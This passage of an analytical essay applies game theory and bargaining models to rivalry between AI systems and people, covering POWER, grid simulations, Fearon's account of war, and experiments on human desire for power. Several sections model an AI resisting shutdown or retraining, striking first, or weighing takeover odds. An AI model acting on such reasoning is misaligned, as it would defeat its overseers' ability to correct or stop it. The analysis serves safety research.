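Thorstad also proposes some simple fixes. In one, the agent estimates the probability that people would judge a plan not to be catastrophic, and multiplies the plan's value by that probability. A plan worth 100 with a 10% chance of passing would count as 10, so the agent would instead choose a harmless plan worth 20 with a 95% chance, which would count as 19. But if the first plan were worth 1,000, it would count as 100 and the agent would choose it. He also suggests ignoring every plan below a certain probability, which avoids this problem but still relies on the agent's estimates being accurate and on people being able to recognise a catastrophic plan.

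Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge several other limits. The agent finds the best plan as if it knew everything, which real systems can't do. It stands outside the world it acts on, which makes self-preservation awkward to represent. Real places also don't have clean boundaries, since smoke from one valley drifts into the next. Most importantly for rivalry, other agents appear only as part of a region, and the model assumes that the agent can predict how they will react. The model doesn't measure what those other agents can do, so it can't be used to work out how much power they lose.

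### Power in a constant-sum game

*Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (Stavrianos and Turner, 2021) defines POWER separately for each player in a game. A player's POWER is the highest reward it could expect by changing its strategy while the other players keep theirs, averaged over the goals it might have. It therefore depends on the other players' strategies, whereas POWER in the single-agent version depends on the agent's state.

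Their theorem shows that in constant-sum games, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total, the players' POWERs add up to at least that total. They equal it only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

Suppose an owner hides ten units of fuel in one of two sheds, and a thief has time to search only one. If the thief picks the right shed, he gets all ten units. Otherwise, the owner keeps them. Each player has only one possible goal, so there is no need to average over goals.

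| Owner hides the fuel in | Thief searches | Owner's POWER | Thief's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always shed 1 | Always shed 1 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Always shed 1 | Either, by coin toss | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Either, by coin toss | Either, by coin toss | 5 | 5 | 10 |

When both always use shed 1, the thief gets all the fuel. But the owner could keep all of it by switching to shed 2, so her POWER is also 10. When both choose a shed by coin toss, neither can do better than 5, and their total POWER falls to 10, the number of units of fuel that exist.

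The proof is short. A player's POWER can't be less than the reward it already expects, because it could keep its current strategy. The rewards add up to 10, so the POWERs add up to at least 10, and any excess is reward the players are missing by playing badly.

Stavrianos and Turner take this to mean that power tends to become scarcer as agents get smarter and stop missing opportunities. But better play doesn't always have this effect. If the owner notices the thief's habit and always uses shed 2, she plays much better, yet the total stays at 20 because the thief could now win everything by switching.

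Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on the post, was bothered that total POWER is highest when everyone plays badly, since bad play doesn't make the players as a group any better off. Turner thought the result described something real and that our intuitions about power were wrong. In the pizza example, each friend could have any toppings as long as the others didn't respond. Likewise, each player in the first row of the table could have all the fuel on the same condition, so adding up their POWERs counts the same fuel twice.

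The theorem provides limited insight into rivalry because it assumes a constant-sum game, in which the players' interests are already opposed. The two AI systems play such a game if each one's chance of success equals its share of the energy, since the two chances always add up to 100%. But if one system needs only three units and the other needs four, both can play perfectly and be certain to succeed. Better play therefore doesn't have to make power scarce, and anyone applying the theorem to people and AI first has to show that their interests are opposed.

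Stavrianos and Turner hoped to extend the result to games where the players' interests are only partly opposed. When a reader asked whether one player's gain in POWER also tends to reduce another's in those games, Stavrianos replied that this was a conjecture. Turner's doubts about treating reward functions as goals apply here as well, and on his website, the post he wrote with Stavrianos now opens with a warning about treating them that way.

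### A human and an AI on a grid

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*, describe simulations of such in-between cases, in which a human and an AI move around a small grid. They compute each agent's POWER in four steps:

1. They draw a reward function for the human and another for the AI.
2. The human learns the best policy for her reward function while the AI moves at random, as if it were part of nature.
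3. They freeze the human's policy, and the AI learns the best policy for its own reward function in response to it.
4. They repeat this for many pairs of reward functions and average how well each agent does from each starting position.

Freezing the human's policy represents an AI that learns so much faster than people that, by comparison, people seem not to change. It also avoids the need to choose an equilibrium. If both agents had to respond perfectly to each other, there could be several equilibria, and the agents' POWERs would depend on which one the modeller chose. The drawback is that the human's policy was the best one only before the AI learned anything.

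Harris and Suo started with two agents on a 3×3 grid. The agents can pass through each other and share a cell, so there are 9 × 9 = 81 joint states. A reward function gives each joint state a random number between 0 and 1.

When the two agents have identical reward functions, their POWERs are identical in every state, so the correlation between them is 1. The human does better when the AI is in the centre, where it can reach more of the grid, because it uses that freedom as she would want.

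When the reward functions are independent, the human does best if she is in the centre and the AI is in a corner. The AI also does best in the centre, but the human's position makes little difference to it. The correlation between their POWERs is about −0.5, so states that are good for one tend to be bad for the other. Harris and Suo call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default", because the agents' goals were unrelated rather than opposed.

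They also tested pairs of agents that have identical rewards with some probability and independent rewards otherwise. The correlation between the two agents' POWERs stayed negative until that probability reached about 20%. They warn that this figure depends heavily on this way of mixing goals, so it isn't an estimate of how much alignment real systems would need.

Agents that can walk through each other can still interfere with each other's goals, because each reward depends on the *joint* state, which includes both agents' positions. Each agent therefore has preferences about where the other one is. The human might love standing in the corner while the AI is in the centre, and hate it when the AI moves one cell to the left. Their goals are statistically independent, but both concern the same joint states.

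If each agent cared only about its own cell, neither could affect the other, and the correlation across the 81 states would be exactly zero. So the result fits Tarsney's narrower claim about agents that want different things from a shared outcome and don't defer to each other, but it doesn't show that agents with unrelated goals are rivals by default. The prover and the ocean modeller don't share such an outcome, and would be rivals only if something they both needed ran short.

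### When they can't share a cell

Harris and Suo then moved the agents to a maze with 31 open cells, which gives 961 joint states. They kept the goals independent and compared short-sighted agents (discount rate 0.1) with far-sighted ones (0.99). They also added a rule that the agents can't occupy the same cell, which lets each block the other's path. The table gives the correlation between the agents' POWERs.

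| | Can share a cell | Can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The rule makes short-sighted agents less opposed because it gives them a shared interest in keeping apart. When two agents stand next to each other in a corridor, each loses a possible move.

For far-sighted agents, the rule has the opposite effect. The maze has a dead-end corridor in its upper right corner, and an AI in the right position can trap the human there. The AI's POWER is highest when the human is in the corridor and the AI is two steps from being able to block the exit. The human's POWER is much lower in those positions. Harris and Suo say that signs of this option appeared quite suddenly as they raised the discount rate above about 0.9, though they don't show the data.

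This is the clearest case in their work of an agent benefiting from another's loss of freedom. Nobody gave the AI a goal of trapping people, yet being able to trap them was valuable on average across its random goals. But foresight alone didn't make the agents more opposed. The far-sighted pair was less opposed than the short-sighted pair when the agents could share a cell, and the two pairs had the same correlation when they couldn't.

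The correlations also don't measure how much POWER the human loses. Two agents' POWER could have a correlation of −1 even if neither ever lost more than a tiny amount. In one comparison with short-sighted agents who can share a cell, the human's POWER is about 4% lower when the AI is at a junction, where it has more options, than when it is in a corridor (0.653 versus 0.680).

The set-up heavily favours the AI, which learns last and knows the human's policy exactly, while the human never learns that the AI has goals. Harris and Suo consider this a useful picture of an extremely dominant AI, but not of the period before such an AI exists, or of two roughly equal opponents. The human also can't threaten the AI or offer it anything, so the simulations can't show whether the two would reach a deal, as rivals often do.

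### Doing well and being in control

The simulations with identical goals reveal a problem with POWER. On the 3×3 grid, the human's POWER is 0.914 when she is in the centre and the AI is in a corner, and 0.921 when they swap places. She has fewer moves in the corner, but the AI can do more for her from the centre. By this measure, a person could be very powerful even if a machine that shared her goals ran all her affairs and nothing she did made any difference.

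*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), which studies an AI that affects a person only through its advice, sets conditions for a measure that avoids this. The measure should track the ability to change outcomes rather than how good the available outcomes already are. It also shouldn't require a probability distribution over reward functions, which the paper calls the known weak point of the power-seeking theorems.

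*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) uses an older measure of control called empowerment, which also doesn't refer to rewards. Empowerment is how much you can learn from an agent's actions about what happens next. If someone is equally likely to make any of four moves, and each leads to a different situation, her empowerment is 2 bits, the information needed to pick out one of four possibilities. If a locked door means that all four moves leave her in the same place, her empowerment is 0.

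In one model, an AI assistant helps one person, the user, while a bystander pursues her own goals nearby. One example is a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, so that the rest of the team can't find a place to meet. The assistant can cause this problem without knowing it.

In simulations by Yang and colleagues, an assistant, a user and a bystander share a grid with walls and boxes. The assistant learns to move the boxes to increase the user's empowerment. Yang and colleagues then compare the bystander's empowerment with its level under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the generated grids, depending on the conditions.

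They also prove that the bystander loses overall if the assistant often enough chooses actions that help the user but hurt her. For example, if it makes 100 more such choices than the reference assistant, and she loses at least 0.2 from each, she loses at least 20 in total. That leaves her worse off overall if her gains elsewhere are at most 15. The theorem only adds up gains and losses, so the simulations matter more because they show how often the losses outweigh the gains in these grids.

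The 96% figure counts any loss as disempowerment, however small. The rate also changed a great deal when the assistant had a different objective on the same grids, and more capable assistants didn't always do more harm. So whether the bystander lost out depended on the assistant's objective as well as on the scarcity of space.

Yang and colleagues trained the assistant to seek power for its user, so these results are evidence about rivalry, not about whether AI systems will pursue power at all. They show that a person can lose control over her surroundings even when nobody wants to take it from her and the AI is doing what its user wants. But the simulated bystander follows a fixed policy, even if the assistant blocks her path every day. A real bystander might learn to take another route or ask the user to have the box moved.

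## Why rivals fight, and when they bargain instead

Unlike the human in Harris and Suo's maze, most rivals can threaten each other or offer something in return, so it is puzzling that they ever fight. A fight destroys things that both sides want, so they should do better by agreeing beforehand on roughly the division it would produce. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that most accounts of war don't explain why states fail to reach such an agreement.

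### The price of a fight

Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 100. If they fight, A has a 60% chance of winning all of it, and the fight costs each side 10. Then:

- fighting is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A;
- fighting is worth 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B.

Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both sides than fighting. In general, if A wins with probability *p* and fighting uses up resources worth *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and *c*<sub>B</sub> to B (as fractions of the prize), the acceptable shares for A run from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The width of this range is the sum of the two amounts, here 20. The range narrows as they shrink, but it doesn't close as long as either is above zero.

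Fearon argued against the common view that war breaks out when both sides expect to gain more from it than it costs them. In the example, both sides do expect a net gain, of 50 and 30, but there are many deals that both would prefer to war. It's easy to make the same mistake about AI. Even if an AI system would gain by taking something from people, it might gain as much or more by asking for a share.

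The result depends on three assumptions. There has to be a true probability that A would win, even if the parties estimate it differently. The prize has to be divisible. And neither side can be risk-seeking, so each must like a guaranteed 50 at least as much as a coin toss for 100 or nothing. Fearon thought the last assumption reasonable for leaders who want to keep their territory and their jobs, with Hitler as a possible exception.

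The assumption that a rival won't prefer a gamble to a guaranteed share is less obviously reasonable for an AI system. If A needs all 100 units of energy to finish a proof, and 70 units are as useless to it as none, it would prefer a 60% chance of getting everything to any share B would accept. Even then, the two could draw lots with the same odds instead of fighting, and save the 20 units that a fight would destroy.

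### Bluffing

Suppose A doesn't know how much a fight would harm B. There is a 60% chance that the harm would be 30 and a 40% chance that it would be only 10. A makes one final demand, and B either accepts it or fights.

- If A demands 70, B accepts in either case, and A gets 70.
- If A demands 90, B accepts if fighting would cost it 30, and fights otherwise. A gets 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74 on average.

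So A demands 90 and runs a 40% risk of a fight, although there was a deal that both would have preferred whatever B's costs were. If B doesn't mind fighting, A has no reason to believe it when it says so, because a B that dreads fighting would say the same thing to get a better offer. Fearon proves that in a game of this kind, letting B make a speech first doesn't change the risk of war, provided A doesn't choose its demand at random. To be believed, B has to do something a more timid B wouldn't dare to do, such as mobilising its army, and that is dangerous in itself.

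The parties may also disagree about who would win. If A puts its own chances at 70% and B puts its own at 60%, A wants at least 60 and B wants at least 50, which adds up to more than the 100 available. Fearon argues that fully rational parties could disagree like this only if one of them knew something the other didn't. Sharing that information could resolve the disagreement, but telling the other side about a secret weapon or a plan of attack often ruins it. A company with hidden monitoring would have this problem, and so would an AI system that had found a hole in the company's security, because the company would close the hole once the system revealed it.

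*War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining a particular war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. The example supports this, since A makes the same demand every time and whether a fight follows depends on something A can't see. The model is therefore more useful for identifying dangerous situations than for predicting which of them will end in a fight.

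### Stakes that are hard to divide

Rivals can usually bargain even over a prize that seems impossible to share. One side can pay the other or give way on something else, or they can take turns. Mafia families in Sicily apparently avoided wars over construction contracts by holding lotteries for them. Fearon accepted that stakes like the Spanish throne, which only one prince can hold at a time, could in principle make war rational, but he doubted that they often do.

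There are also compromises between leaving an AI system on and switching it off. People could run the system for fewer hours, or save a copy and promise to restart it later. But getting everyone to stick to a compromise is often harder than finding one. The people holding the saved copy could still delete it, just as a family that lost the lottery could still start shooting.

### A deal that nobody can promise to keep

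A deal can fail even when both sides know all the relevant facts. Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 100 in each of four periods. B would win a fight now with probability 0.4, but A is growing stronger, and from the second period on, B's probability of winning would be only 0.1. Each side loses 10 by fighting, and the winner gets the prize in all the remaining periods.

If they are still at peace in the second period, B could fight for the remaining 300, which would be worth 0.1 × 300 − 10 = 20. A knows this, so it can hold B to 20 in total over the last three periods. The most that A can offer B in the first period is the whole prize. For B, then:

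- peace is worth at most 100 + 20 = 120;
- fighting now is worth 0.4 × 400 − 10 = 150.

So B attacks at once, even though the fight destroys 20 and both would prefer certain peaceful divisions. If B got 40 in every period, it would have 160 and A would have 240, while A expects only 0.6 × 400 − 10 = 230 from the fight. A would therefore promise this division. But once the second period came, A could do better by breaking the promise, and B knows that. The upstream farmer who takes payment in spring and still controls the gate in August could likewise gain by breaking the agreement.

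In Fearon's account, B attacks because it fears the peace it would otherwise have to accept, not because it expects A to attack later. In this example A would never attack, since it can get what it wants without fighting. B doesn't need to think that A is greedy or deceitful, because any party in A's position would have the same reason to ask for more.

Whether a deal holds depends on the size of the shift. If B's chance fell only to 0.25, fighting in the second period would be worth 0.25 × 300 − 10 = 65, so peace could be worth up to 165 to B and a deal would hold. If B's chance fell below 0.2, the deal would fail. A therefore has a reason to limit its own growth, or to pass some of its new strength to B, if it can do so in a way that B can check.

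People and AI systems could both have reason to act early, because each may expect to lose power by waiting. If AI systems become more capable every year, people may have reason to switch them off while they still can. An AI system that expects its developers to retrain or replace it next month is in the same position. Its chances of resisting may be poor today, but it will have none once its successor is running.

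Concessions can cause the same problem when they make the recipient stronger. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more. Computing power also strengthens whoever holds it, so if people give an AI system more of it to keep the peace, the system may be in a better position to ask for more next year.

### First strikes

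The third kind of commitment problem arises when attacking first gives an advantage. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than meet in a gunfight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back.

In the earlier example, A and B compete for a single prize of 100, and fighting costs each of them 10. If A wins 75% of the time when it strikes first but only 45% when B does, striking first is worth 65 to A and 45 to B. A deal that kept both from striking would have to give them a total of 110, which is more than the prize. If the advantage of striking first is smaller, so that A wins 65% of the time when it strikes first and 55% when B does, they need only 55 and 35, and any division that gives A between 55 and 65 will hold.

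People who deal with each other repeatedly can often keep a bargain by threatening to retaliate if the other breaks it. That doesn't work for the gunslingers, because whichever one is killed can't retaliate. Still, Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages among states are often large enough to rule out every deal. He thought they mostly narrow the range of possible deals, so that bluffing and other problems are more likely to end in war.

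### The security dilemma

The downstream farmer worries about dry years, so he buys a digger to deepen his pond. The digger could also tear out his neighbour's gate, so she hires two men to guard it. The guards could just as easily keep him away from the river. Both farmers want only to keep the water they have, but each now has more to fear from the other.

The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed this problem, known as the security dilemma, in a 1978 article. Steps that make one state safer make another less safe, often against the first state's wishes. The dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell which of the two a state is preparing for. If the farmer had bought a water tank instead of a digger, his neighbour would have had nothing to worry about.

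An AI system might copy itself to a second data centre so that a fire wouldn't interrupt its work. This would look like preparation for escape to the company that runs it. The company might respond by installing a faster off switch, which would look to the system like a sign that the company was preparing to shut it down. Some precautions don't threaten the other side in this way. For example, a hospital that keeps its equipment off any network the system can reach protects its patients without making shutdown more likely.

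*Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* describes a model by Saklakov that shows how such fears can reinforce each other. At each step people might shut the system down, and the system can remove that risk permanently by confronting them, with a one-time loss of reward. Suppose it receives a reward of 1 per step, with a discount factor of 0.9, so that running forever is worth 10. If there is a 1% chance of shutdown before each later step, continuing peacefully is worth about 9.2, and confrontation is better only if the loss is less than about 0.8. If the chance is 10%, continuing peacefully is worth about 5.3, and confrontation is better if the loss is less than about 4.7. So if people react to a suspicious system by becoming more likely to shut it down, they give it a much stronger reason to resist.

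Fearon thought the security dilemma couldn't explain war by itself, because two frightened parties would still rather make a deal than fight. Something else has to stop them from making one, usually one of the problems above. Either the farmers can't see each other's motives, or whoever moves first has a big advantage. But the dilemma can create those problems where they didn't exist before, as the digger did.

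*Reframing AGI Confrontation* suggests that the system could avoid both submitting and fighting by cooperating with people while it builds its own industry in space, becoming less exposed to shutdown each year. Early confrontation would be less attractive because the system would still need parts and energy from Earth. But the plan would also make the system steadily stronger relative to people, which is what made B attack. The paper acknowledges that people may be unable to promise lasting cooperation, and that the system may be unable to prove it won't take over when it can.

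### When an attempt pays

Carlsmith's later work looks at the decision from the AI system's side. He compares its best plan for taking over with its best peaceful alternative, and asks about five things:

- how satisfied it would be with the peaceful alternative;
- how much it would value the world it would control if it won;
- how much it objects to what it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing;
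- how likely it is to succeed;
- how bad a failed attempt would be for it.

The table gives some invented values and the chance of success above which an attempt would be worthwhile. The objections to lying and killing are subtracted from the value of success.

| Success | Peaceful alternative | Failure | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 0 | 70% |
| 100 | 70 | −50 | 80% |
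| 90 | 70 | −50 | 86% |
| 90 | 85 | −50 | 96% |

None of these changes makes the system harmless, but together they raise the required chance from 70% to 96%. People might be able to influence each one through training, through security, or by treating the system better.

Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for catastrophe avoid these calculations by assuming an AI that can take over very easily and in many ways. Such an AI needn't worry about failing, and it can look for a route that its scruples don't forbid, like Omohundro's chess robot stepping outside the ten-foot limit around a cash machine. Even a tiny gain is then enough to motivate a takeover, such as the extra certainty that Bostrom's paperclip counter gets from checking again. But a 1% chance of losing its paperclips in the attempt would deter that agent.

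Shulman (2010) made a related point in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*. An AI that might defeat humanity, but can't be confident of it, is less dangerous because it is less likely to win and therefore has less reason to try. Shulman suggested that if people can't make AI systems reliably safe, they could still build ones whose goals take few resources to satisfy, and could bind themselves to treat potentially dangerous systems well enough that those systems would gain little from aggression.

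How well an offer of resources prevents a fight depends on what the system wants. Suppose there are 1,000 units of energy and people offer a system five of them. If it can use only five, it has no reason to try to take more, however likely it is to succeed. If it values every unit equally, and would lose only its five units by failing, it should try to take the rest whenever its chance of success is above 0.5%. To raise that threshold to 90%, people would have to offer it 900 units. Giving a system goals that are easy to satisfy therefore does far more to prevent a fight than making it a larger offer. But developers may not get the goals they intend, and a small share would never satisfy a system like the paperclip counter.

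### Property rights for machines

Generosity also has to be believable. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, argue that current law makes believable generosity almost impossible because an AI system is its owner's property. A misaligned system spends computing time on its own goal, so the company gains by replacing or retraining it, and the law supports the company. The system therefore gains by stopping the company. Salib and Goldstein model this conflict as a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. For people, "attack" includes shutting the system down, retraining it or controlling it completely. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell.

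| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

The two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. If the other side attacks, each gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by not attacking. If the other side doesn't attack, each gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. So both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each.

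Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down if they can, which leaves little else to threaten it with. The company also has more reason to switch off a dangerous system than a single column for "people" suggests, because it gets the benefit of a better replacement while much of the risk of retaliation falls on everyone else. Fearon deliberately left such cases out of his model, which treats each state as one decision-maker.

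The conclusion depends entirely on the payoffs. A deal would have to give each side 5,000 to remove the temptation to strike first, but peace produces only 6,000 in total. This is the most extreme form of the gunslingers' problem, which Fearon doubted that states often face. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs would give a different game, and say they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape. The table shows what would follow if striking first were worth that much. Whether it will be depends on things like how quickly a system could disable its opponents and how reliably people could find all its copies.

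An obvious reform would be to give AI systems a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed. In Salib and Goldstein's version, people can still make the system work mostly for them but must treat it a little better. If it obeys, it gets 1,500 and people get 3,500. The system then prefers obeying to fighting, which would get it 1,000, and people prefer using its labour to leaving it alone, so the two sides keep an unhappy peace.

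This peace is fragile. Suppose a successful surprise attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. People would have to give the AI more than 1,000 to make it obey, and keep more than 3,000 to be better off than if they left it alone. These add up to more than the 3,999 available, so no such right can work. The promise is also hard to believe, because people lose whatever the AI gains and could always change the law back.

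Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. They have in mind contracts for ordinary trades, such as computing power for a cancer drug, which leave both sides better off. A party that destroys its trading partner gives up all future trades with it. They expect that a contract in which the two sides simply promised not to destroy each other would be useless, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach.

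Suppose trade is worth another 500 a year to each side. After five years, peace is worth 3,000 + 5 × 500 = 5,500, which is more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack. This avoids the gunslingers' problem. A dead partner can't retaliate, but killing it also ends the trade, so the attacker loses the value of that trade without anyone having to punish it.

Trade doesn't remove every reason to attack, though. With these numbers, a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking (1,000 instead of 0). So two parties that both prefer peace may fight because neither trusts the other. And if trade strengthens the AI faster than it strengthens people, it can worsen the commitment problem that gave B its reason to strike. Salib and Goldstein think the danger of AI systems using their rights to gain power is smaller than it looks. They also argue that a system with property has something to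 lose, so the law could begin to punish it for fraud or violence.

### What a stronger party gains from trade

Salib and Goldstein's proposal is for moderately powerful AI systems, which could do serious harm but would take a real risk by fighting. They concede that a much stronger system might need nothing from people and have nothing to fear from them. But they think AI may take longer to reach that point than many expect, because of what economists call comparative advantage.

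Suppose that in an hour an AI can check 1,000 pages of a proof or repair 100 solar panels, while a person can check one page or repair one panel. The AI is better at both, but repairing a panel takes it as long as checking ten pages, while it takes the person only as long as checking one. If the person repairs a panel and the AI checks five pages in return, both gain. The person gets five pages checked for an hour's work instead of one, and the AI gets a panel repaired in the time it takes to check five pages instead of ten.

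This is sound economics, but it compares trading with leaving the other party alone, not with robbing them. Even on the best possible terms, the AI gains less than ten pages from an hour of the person's work. The person also uses land, food and energy. If those resources could run another copy of the AI for 40 seconds in each hour, the AI would gain about 11 pages an hour by taking them, so it would do better without the person. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent would make the same choice.

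Comparative advantage also does not guarantee that people can live on what they earn. An AI values a person's work because its own time is scarce. If anyone can run another copy of the AI for $100 an hour, and it repairs 100 panels in that time, a repair costs $1. A person who repairs one panel an hour can then earn at most $1 an hour, which may not be enough to buy food. Salib and Goldstein expect AI labour to be so valuable that AI systems will hand lesser jobs to people. That seems plausible while computing power limits how many copies can run, but much less plausible if copies become cheap.

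Fearon's model lets us calculate how much trade protects people. Suppose the AI would win a fight with probability 0.99, each side would lose 1 by fighting, and the prize is worth 100 and includes everything people own. Fighting is worth 98 to the AI, so both sides would still prefer some deals to fighting, but those deals leave people with at most 2. If fighting would also lose the AI people's work, worth another 5 to it, it would accept as little as 93 to keep the peace, and people could keep up to 7. Any moral reluctance to harm people would raise the amount they could keep in the same way.

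A deal like that would avoid a war, but people would still lose almost everything. A strong party might bargain to avoid the losses of fighting, but it doesn't have to offer more than those losses are worth to it. So an argument that advanced AI systems would rather trade than fight is only partly reassuring unless it also shows that people would have something valuable to sell or some way to inflict heavy losses on a conqueror.

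Some of the losses from fighting could come from other AI systems, which might not want a rival to control everything. The two-player models leave this out. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, is a research agenda on catastrophic failures of cooperation among AI systems. Better bargaining would prevent some of these failures, and it could help if agents let others verify that they keep their promises, as Bostrom suggests they might. But two systems that avoid a war by dividing what they would have fought over don't need to consult anyone weaker, even if some of it belongs to people.

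## Evidence from people and states

The parties in these models do whatever best achieves the goals the modeller gives them. People and states have their own goals and a long record of acting on them, and many clearly seek power. This supports instrumental convergence only if they seek power for what it lets them do, and their power-seeking threatens others only if the kind of power they seek leaves others worse off.

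### Power as a means and power as an end

In 1938 the philosopher Bertrand Russell compared two politicians. One goes into politics to get certain laws enacted. The other wants only personal success, and adopts whatever programme seems likely to bring it. Both run for office, but only the first seeks power as an instrumental goal. If most people are like the second, their behaviour shows that humans enjoy power, which is little evidence that a machine without that taste would seek it.

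Watching politicians won't show which kind they are, because office brings pay, status and influence all at once. Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025), in *Who wants Power?*, designed an experiment in which power has no practical use:

1. A participant makes ten choices between two ways of paying a pair of strangers. One way gives each stranger 2,000 points. The other gives one of them 3,000 and the other a smaller or larger amount, which a program adjusts until the participant has no preference between the two payments.
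2. Two new strangers will receive one of those two payments. The participant can pay to choose it herself, pay to avoid choosing, or leave the choice to someone else for nothing.

Her own earnings don't depend on which payment the strangers get, and she chooses in private, so no one can admire her for the choice. Since she likes both payments equally, choosing between them herself can't improve the result. If she still pays to choose, she must value choosing for its own sake.

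Gomez-Martinez and Herz ran the experiment online with 1,800 people in six countries, and found two equally good payments for 1,514 of them. Of those 1,514, 41.4% were willing to pay to keep the choice, 39.8% would pay nothing either way, and 18.8% would pay to get rid of it. Those who wanted the choice would give up 8.2% of their money for it, and the average across all 1,514 was 2.5%. So a large minority like having power over other people for its own sake, but not very much, judging by what they would pay.

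In a related game from Pikulina and Tergiman's *Preferences for Power*, people could pay a fixed fee to set another player's earnings anywhere from $0 to $16.30, and a substantial fraction did. In *The Allures of Power*, Gidseg (2025) changed the game so that people could choose how much power to buy. Each player starts with $12.30, and one can spend up to $2 on the ability to change the other's earnings. The more she spends, the bigger the change she can make.

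If each dollar buys changes of up to $2, a player who wants to give her partner an extra dollar needs to spend only 50 cents. If she spends a whole dollar to do this, she has paid 50 cents for options she doesn't use. Gidseg found that people often did this. Many also spent just as much when they controlled only their partner's points, which were worth nothing. It made no difference whether the partner would learn who had been in charge, so Gidseg concluded that people liked simply having the options.

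She also sorted people by what they did with their power.

| Type | Behaviour | Share of subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Capricious | Raised their partner's earnings at least once and lowered them at least once | 37% |
| Benevolent | Bought power and never lowered their partner's earnings | 28% |
| Selfish | Bought power once at most | 24% |
| Malevolent | Bought power and never raised their partner's earnings | 10% |

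Wanting power over someone is therefore different from wanting to hurt them. Even the capricious subjects left their partners slightly better off overall. But the subjects were spending small sums in a laboratory that offered little else to buy, and some may have bought power just to have something to do. People who compete for high office may also differ from the average subject. Gomez-Martinez and Herz found that those who paid more to keep the choice tended to care less about equality and to think better of strong leaders and army rule.

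These results fit LeCun and Zador's view that humans evolved a liking for dominance, and they weaken the case for treating human ambition as proof that any intelligent agent would find power useful. Some of that case remains, because people presumably evolved a taste for power when it helped their ancestors survive and have children. A system that repeatedly gained from power during training might likewise come to want power for its own sake, as the key collector did with keys, and would then keep wanting it after it stopped serving any other goal.

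### Freedom from other people

Someone may want a promotion in order to direct other people or to be free from their direction. Lammers, Stoker and colleagues (2016), in *To Have Control Over or to Be Free From Others?*, compared these two motives in nine experimental and correlational studies across Europe, the United States and India. People who experienced power as autonomy, meaning freedom from others' influence, wanted it more, but experiencing it as influence over others did not predict wanting it. Gaining autonomy also satisfied the desire for power, while gaining influence did not.

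Whether seeking power, in the broad sense, leads to rivalry depends a great deal on whether someone else must lose power. A downstream farmer who wants to stop depending on his neighbour for water can dig a well, which may leave her no worse off. But if he wants to decide how much water she uses, he has to take that decision from her.

The wish to be free is less harmless when power over others is the only way to fulfil it, because that power then becomes an instrumental goal. If a farmer has nowhere to dig a well and the river is the only water for miles, he can be safe from his neighbour's decisions only by controlling her gate. He might also want to control it because he doesn't trust her. *Cynical people desire power but rarely acquire it* (Stavrova, 2023) suggests that people who think others can't be relied on may see power as a way to be less vulnerable to them. This is close to Hobbes's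 explanation of why a contented man still wants more power.

Economists have tried to measure how much people value control for its own sake. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, studied a game in which a principal (the person in charge) can keep or hand to an agent the right to make a decision that affects them both. Principals valued the right more than its effect on their earnings could explain. The extra value was higher when more was at stake and when the principal and the agent had more similar interests. The last result is surprising if people want control as a safeguard, because a principal needs less protection from an agent with similar interests.

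Bartling and colleagues couldn't tell whether principals enjoyed affecting the agent's earnings or disliked having the agent affect theirs. Neri and Rommeswinkel (2014), in *Decision Rights*, took up that question. They ask what would have happened if somebody's preferences had been different:

- I have freedom if a change in my preferences would have changed my outcome.
- I have power if it would have changed yours.
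- I face interference if a change in your preferences would have changed my outcome.

If the boss of a two-person firm makes every decision, she has freedom and power and faces no interference, while her employee faces interference and has neither freedom nor power.

In Neri and Rommeswinkel's experiment, one player bids for the right to make a choice that affects both players. If her bid fails, the other player makes the choice. The amounts of freedom, power and interference at stake vary between rounds, so her bids show which of them she cares about. After allowing for each person's dislike of risk, Neri and Rommeswinkel estimated that people valued the right above its practical value by an average of about 20% of the stake. For example, if the best outcome paid $10 more than the worst, people would bid about $2 extra. Dislike of interference best explained the bids of 56% to 77% of participants,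 depending on the treatment and the estimation method. They found only weak evidence that people wanted freedom or power for its own sake.

However, in *The Role of Non-Interference in Preferences for Autonomy in Pay* (2020), Pikulina and Tergiman found that most people would not pay to reduce interference with their earnings when doing so had no practical benefit. The minority who would pay gave up a meaningful part of their earnings.

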